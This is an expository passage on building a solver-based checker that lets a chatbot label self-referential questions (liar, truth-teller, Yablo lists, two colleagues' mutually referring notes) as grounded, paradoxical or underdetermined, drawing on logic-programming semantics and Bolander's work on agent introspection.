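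The software uses a solver to search for an assignment that works. If the solver finds one, the software adds a condition that excludes it and searches again. Two searches are enough to show whether there are no working assignments, exactly one, or several.

Statements about the system's own reply stay unknown during the evaluation, as the reply rule requires. For the counting step, the software can translate "I will answer no to this" as "this is not true", which gives "Will you answer no?" the same label as the liar sentence. The software cannot translate "Will you decline?" this way, so the system should decline to answer it without counting.

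### An example with two notes

Suppose two colleagues have each left a note in a customer's file. Nora's note reads, "The invoice has been paid, or Omar's note is wrong." Omar's reads, "Nora's note is wrong." Their manager asks the system, "Is Nora's note right?"

Nora's note depends on the invoice and on Omar's note, and Omar's depends on hers, so the graph has a loop. If the system looks up the invoice and finds that the customer has paid, the first half of Nora's note is true. The system therefore marks her note true in round 1 and Omar's false in round 2, so the query is grounded despite the loop. If the manager had asked about Omar's note, the label would be "grounded false" and the reply "no".

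If the customer has not paid, Nora's note amounts to "Omar's note is wrong", and neither note gets a value. The label then depends on what Omar wrote:

| Invoice | Omar's note | Label | Reply about Nora's note |
|---|---|---|---|
| paid | "Nora's note is wrong." | grounded true | "Yes, because the invoice has been paid." |
| unpaid | "Nora's note is wrong." | several | "I can't say. Either note could be right if the other is wrong, and nothing else decides between them." |
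| unpaid | "Nora's note is right." | no consistent assignment | "I can't say. If her note is right, it is wrong, and if it is wrong, it is right." |
| unpaid | "Both notes are right." | exactly one, but ungrounded | "Nothing outside the notes settles this. The only consistent reading makes hers right and Omar's wrong." |

The last reply gives the manager the puzzle's solution without asserting that Nora's note is right. This matters because, as the truth-teller examples showed, a user can add a statement that leaves only the assignment they want.

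Before explaining the label "several", the system needs to check whether the query is true in some consistent assignments and false in others. "The truth-teller is true or it is not true" has two consistent assignments but is true in both, so it would be false to explain that "either answer would fit". To check, the system can use the solver to look for an assignment where the query is true and then for one where it is false.

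### Well-founded semantics and its relatives

The same problem arises in logic programming, where a program is a list of rules such as "conclude A if B holds and C does not," and rules can refer to one another in a circle. *The well-founded semantics for general logic programs* (Van Gelder, Ross and Schlipf, 1991) introduced one of the two dominant ways to interpret such programs. This method computes a least fixed point and labels each possible conclusion true, false or undefined.

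Baumgartner's *The Well-Founded Model* gives the example of a game in which a position is winning if the player can move from it to a position that is not winning. The only moves are from c to d, from a to b and from b to a. Position d has no moves, so it is not winning, which makes c winning. Positions a and b are undefined, because each is winning exactly when the other is not. Nora's and Omar's original notes are in the same situation as a and b when the invoice is unpaid.

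The well-founded semantics differs from Kripke's construction on the truth-teller, which corresponds to the rule "conclude q if q". It makes q false, because it treats as false anything that the rules could establish only by assuming it. This is sensible for many programs. For example, if the rules define which towns a driver can reach from a depot, and two towns have roads only to each other, the well-founded semantics correctly makes both unreachable. But a chatbot that answered "no" about the truth-teller would be choosing arbitrarily.

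The logician Melvin Fitting's version, the Kripke–Kleene semantics, leaves q undefined. *A uniform approach to logic programming semantics* presents this semantics as the least fixed point of a monotone operator, as in Kripke's theory. The Kripke–Kleene semantics is therefore the better model for the checker.

The choice of solver matters too. The other dominant approach, stable model semantics, returns complete assignments of true and false but excludes those where a conclusion is true only because it supports itself. Liu and Stoller (2016), in *Founded Semantics and Constraint Semantics of Logic Rules*, compared the approaches on small programs, which correspond to these statements:

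| Statement | Well-founded | Kripke–Kleene | Stable models | All consistent assignments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This is not true" | undefined | undefined | none | none |
| "This is true" | false | undefined | one (false) | two |
| "This is true or not true" | undefined | undefined | none | one (true) |
| "This is true and not true" | false | undefined | one (false) | one (false) |
| Two statements that deny each other | undefined | undefined | two | two |

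A checker should use a solver that counts every consistent assignment. If it counted only stable models, it would report that "This is true or not true" has no consistent assignment, even though the sentence can consistently be true. Language models make the same mistake about solvable circular systems.

Liu and Stoller's own proposal is the closest precedent for the five labels. It first computes a least fixed point, then finds every way to fill in the undefined values that satisfies the rules. They interpret no solution as conflict, several as ignorance and exactly one as imprecision. With suitable settings, the first stage matches the Kripke–Kleene semantics and takes time proportional to the size of the program after each rule has been written out for every case it covers. Finding all solutions can take exponential time.

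The checker has to finish evaluating a question before it chooses a reply, because a rule that tests for "undefined" during the evaluation can come out undefined too. Suppose a programmer adds the rule "a position is a draw if it is neither winning nor losing" to the game. Under the well-founded semantics, this rule is undefined for exactly the positions that are draws. The rule "decline if the answer is neither yes nor no" would fail in the same way. In *Knowledge of Uncertain Worlds*, Liu and Stoller (2019) propose a language that completes the evaluation first and then lets later rules treat "undefined" as an ordinary property that a conclusion has or lacks.

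### Agents that reason about their own knowledge

In *Logical Theories for Agent Introspection*, Bolander (2003) used dependency graphs to determine when an AI agent can safely reason about what it knows. The danger comes from sentences such as "The agent does not know this sentence", which causes the same problem as Weaver's "This sentence is not provable." Because nobody can know a falsehood, the agent can prove that it does not know the sentence. But that proves the sentence itself, so the agent comes to know it. In classical logic, the agent could then derive any conclusion from this contradiction.

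An agent can run into this problem with a useful thought. Bolander imagines a user asking a robot to move a striped block that the robot has no information about. The robot should notice that it knows nothing about the block and ask where the block is. But "I know nothing about the striped block" is itself information about the block, so the statement is false if the robot knows it.

Bolander draws an arrow from each sentence to every sentence it refers to, and from a claim about all sentences to each of its instances. If no endless path (including a loop) starts at a sentence, evaluating from the bottom up always gives that sentence a value. If the graph has no endless paths at all, its sentences can be assigned truth values consistently, whatever they state about one another.

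He then proves that the agent can apply principles such as "If I know something, it is true" without contradiction, provided it applies them only to certain sentences. These sentences may generalize about the agent's knowledge only within a set of simpler sentences chosen in advance. The robot can therefore safely reason about "I know no basic fact about the striped block", because basic facts, such as that the block is on the floor, do not mention knowledge. The theorem does not cover "None of my beliefs contradict each other", only a version limited to simpler beliefs.

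In the proof, Bolander evaluates the sentences he can, fills in the settled values and removes the arrows that start at settled sentences. He shows that if the remaining sentences have a consistent assignment, so does the whole system. The checker can therefore give the solver only the sentences left unsettled.

### Which parts exist

Software for evaluating and counting already exists. Liu and Stoller mention XSB, a system that computes the well-founded semantics. Bae confirmed the solutions of the test systems by trying every assignment and by using Z3, a general-purpose solver. Bolander's results are theorems about what an agent could safely do. Liu and Stoller's 2016 paper lists efficient implementations as future work.

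Translation is the least tested step. In Bae's work, a program turned formulas into English, but a chatbot has to turn English into formulas. Some systems from 2023 passed other translated reasoning problems to an external solver. Bae suggests doing the same with circular statements but did not try it. The models' poor results on the constraint twins do not settle how well it would work, because the models received finished formulas and had to solve them unaided.

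Even a good translator could fail often on longer systems. If a model translates each statement correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all six statements of a system right only about 74% of the time.

Bae's experiment also gives no direct evidence about declining to answer, because the prompt did not let the models decline. A test of the full procedure should include both ordinary and ungrounded questions and count wrongly withheld answers separately from wrongly given ones. It should also record whether the model follows the checker's label when its own judgment differs.

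### Where the check can fail

#### Translation and context

A small misreading can change the label. If the model translates Omar's "Both notes are right" as "Nora's note is right", the label for the unpaid invoice changes from "exactly one" to "no consistent assignment". The solver's result would be correct for the formulas it received, but those formulas would misstate what Omar wrote. The system can make such errors easier to spot by stating its interpretation in the reply, as in "I take Omar to mean that both notes are right."

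References through context are harder to translate. For "Is what you just said true?", the software has to find a particular message in the transcript. For "Is the claim in the longest message here true?", it has to compare lengths, and the question is about itself if its own message is the longest. Bolander's formal version of the knowledge paradox also refers to itself by description. It states that the agent knows no sentence meeting a certain description, and it is the only sentence that does.

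*An introduction to Bolander, Hendricks, Pedersen (eds.): Self-Reference* (Bolander, 2006) summarizes an argument by the computer scientist Don Perlis that reference always requires an agent who refers, so a formal sentence never refers to anything by itself. If Perlis is right, then to draw a question's graph, the software needs information about who is speaking and what they mean to refer to, as well as the question's text.

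#### Facts nobody has checked

Suppose nobody has looked up Nora's invoice. Her note stays unknown, and a solver that can set the customer's payment to either true or false finds several consistent assignments. The system would then report that nothing decides between the notes, although checking the accounts might. Standard logic-programming tools make a different mistake. Liu and Stoller point out that both the well-founded and the stable model semantics treat unstated facts as false, so the tool would treat the invoice as unpaid.

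The right reply is "I don't know, because I haven't checked whether the invoice has been paid." The software can recognize this case by running the procedure twice, first assuming the invoice is paid and then assuming it is unpaid. If either run gives a grounded answer, the missing fact matters. With $k$ unchecked facts this can take $2^k$ runs, so looking up the facts first is usually better.

The solver must not treat the system's actions as unknowns either. Smullyan's question asks whether the system will either answer no or pay. A checker that left payment open would return the label "exactly one" and report to the user that the only consistent reading includes a payment.

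#### Endless lists without a loop

Yablo's endless list, in which each sentence states that all the later ones are untrue, defeats the search for loops. The paradox arises as follows:

1. Suppose some sentence is true. Then all later sentences are untrue, including the next one.
2. But everything after the next sentence is also untrue, which is what the next sentence states. So the next sentence is true, which contradicts step 1.
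3. Therefore no sentence on the list is true.
4. But then everything after the first sentence is untrue, so the first sentence is true after all.

Numbered levels like Tarski's rule out this paradox only if there is a lowest level. Bolander explains that if the levels go down forever, the list fits into a hierarchy in which every sentence is about lower levels.

A checker could give wrong answers if it cuts the list short. If it keeps only the first 1,000 sentences, the last one has nothing after it, so "all the later ones are untrue" holds trivially. The checker would then label sentence 1,000 grounded and true and the other 999 false. If it kept one more sentence, sentence 1,000 would become false. The software should mark everything beyond the cutoff as unknown, so that all 1,000 sentences stay unknown and the system declines to answer. It also has to skip the test that attributes the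 problem to a missing fact or a bad translation whenever it finds no loops, because neither is the cause here.
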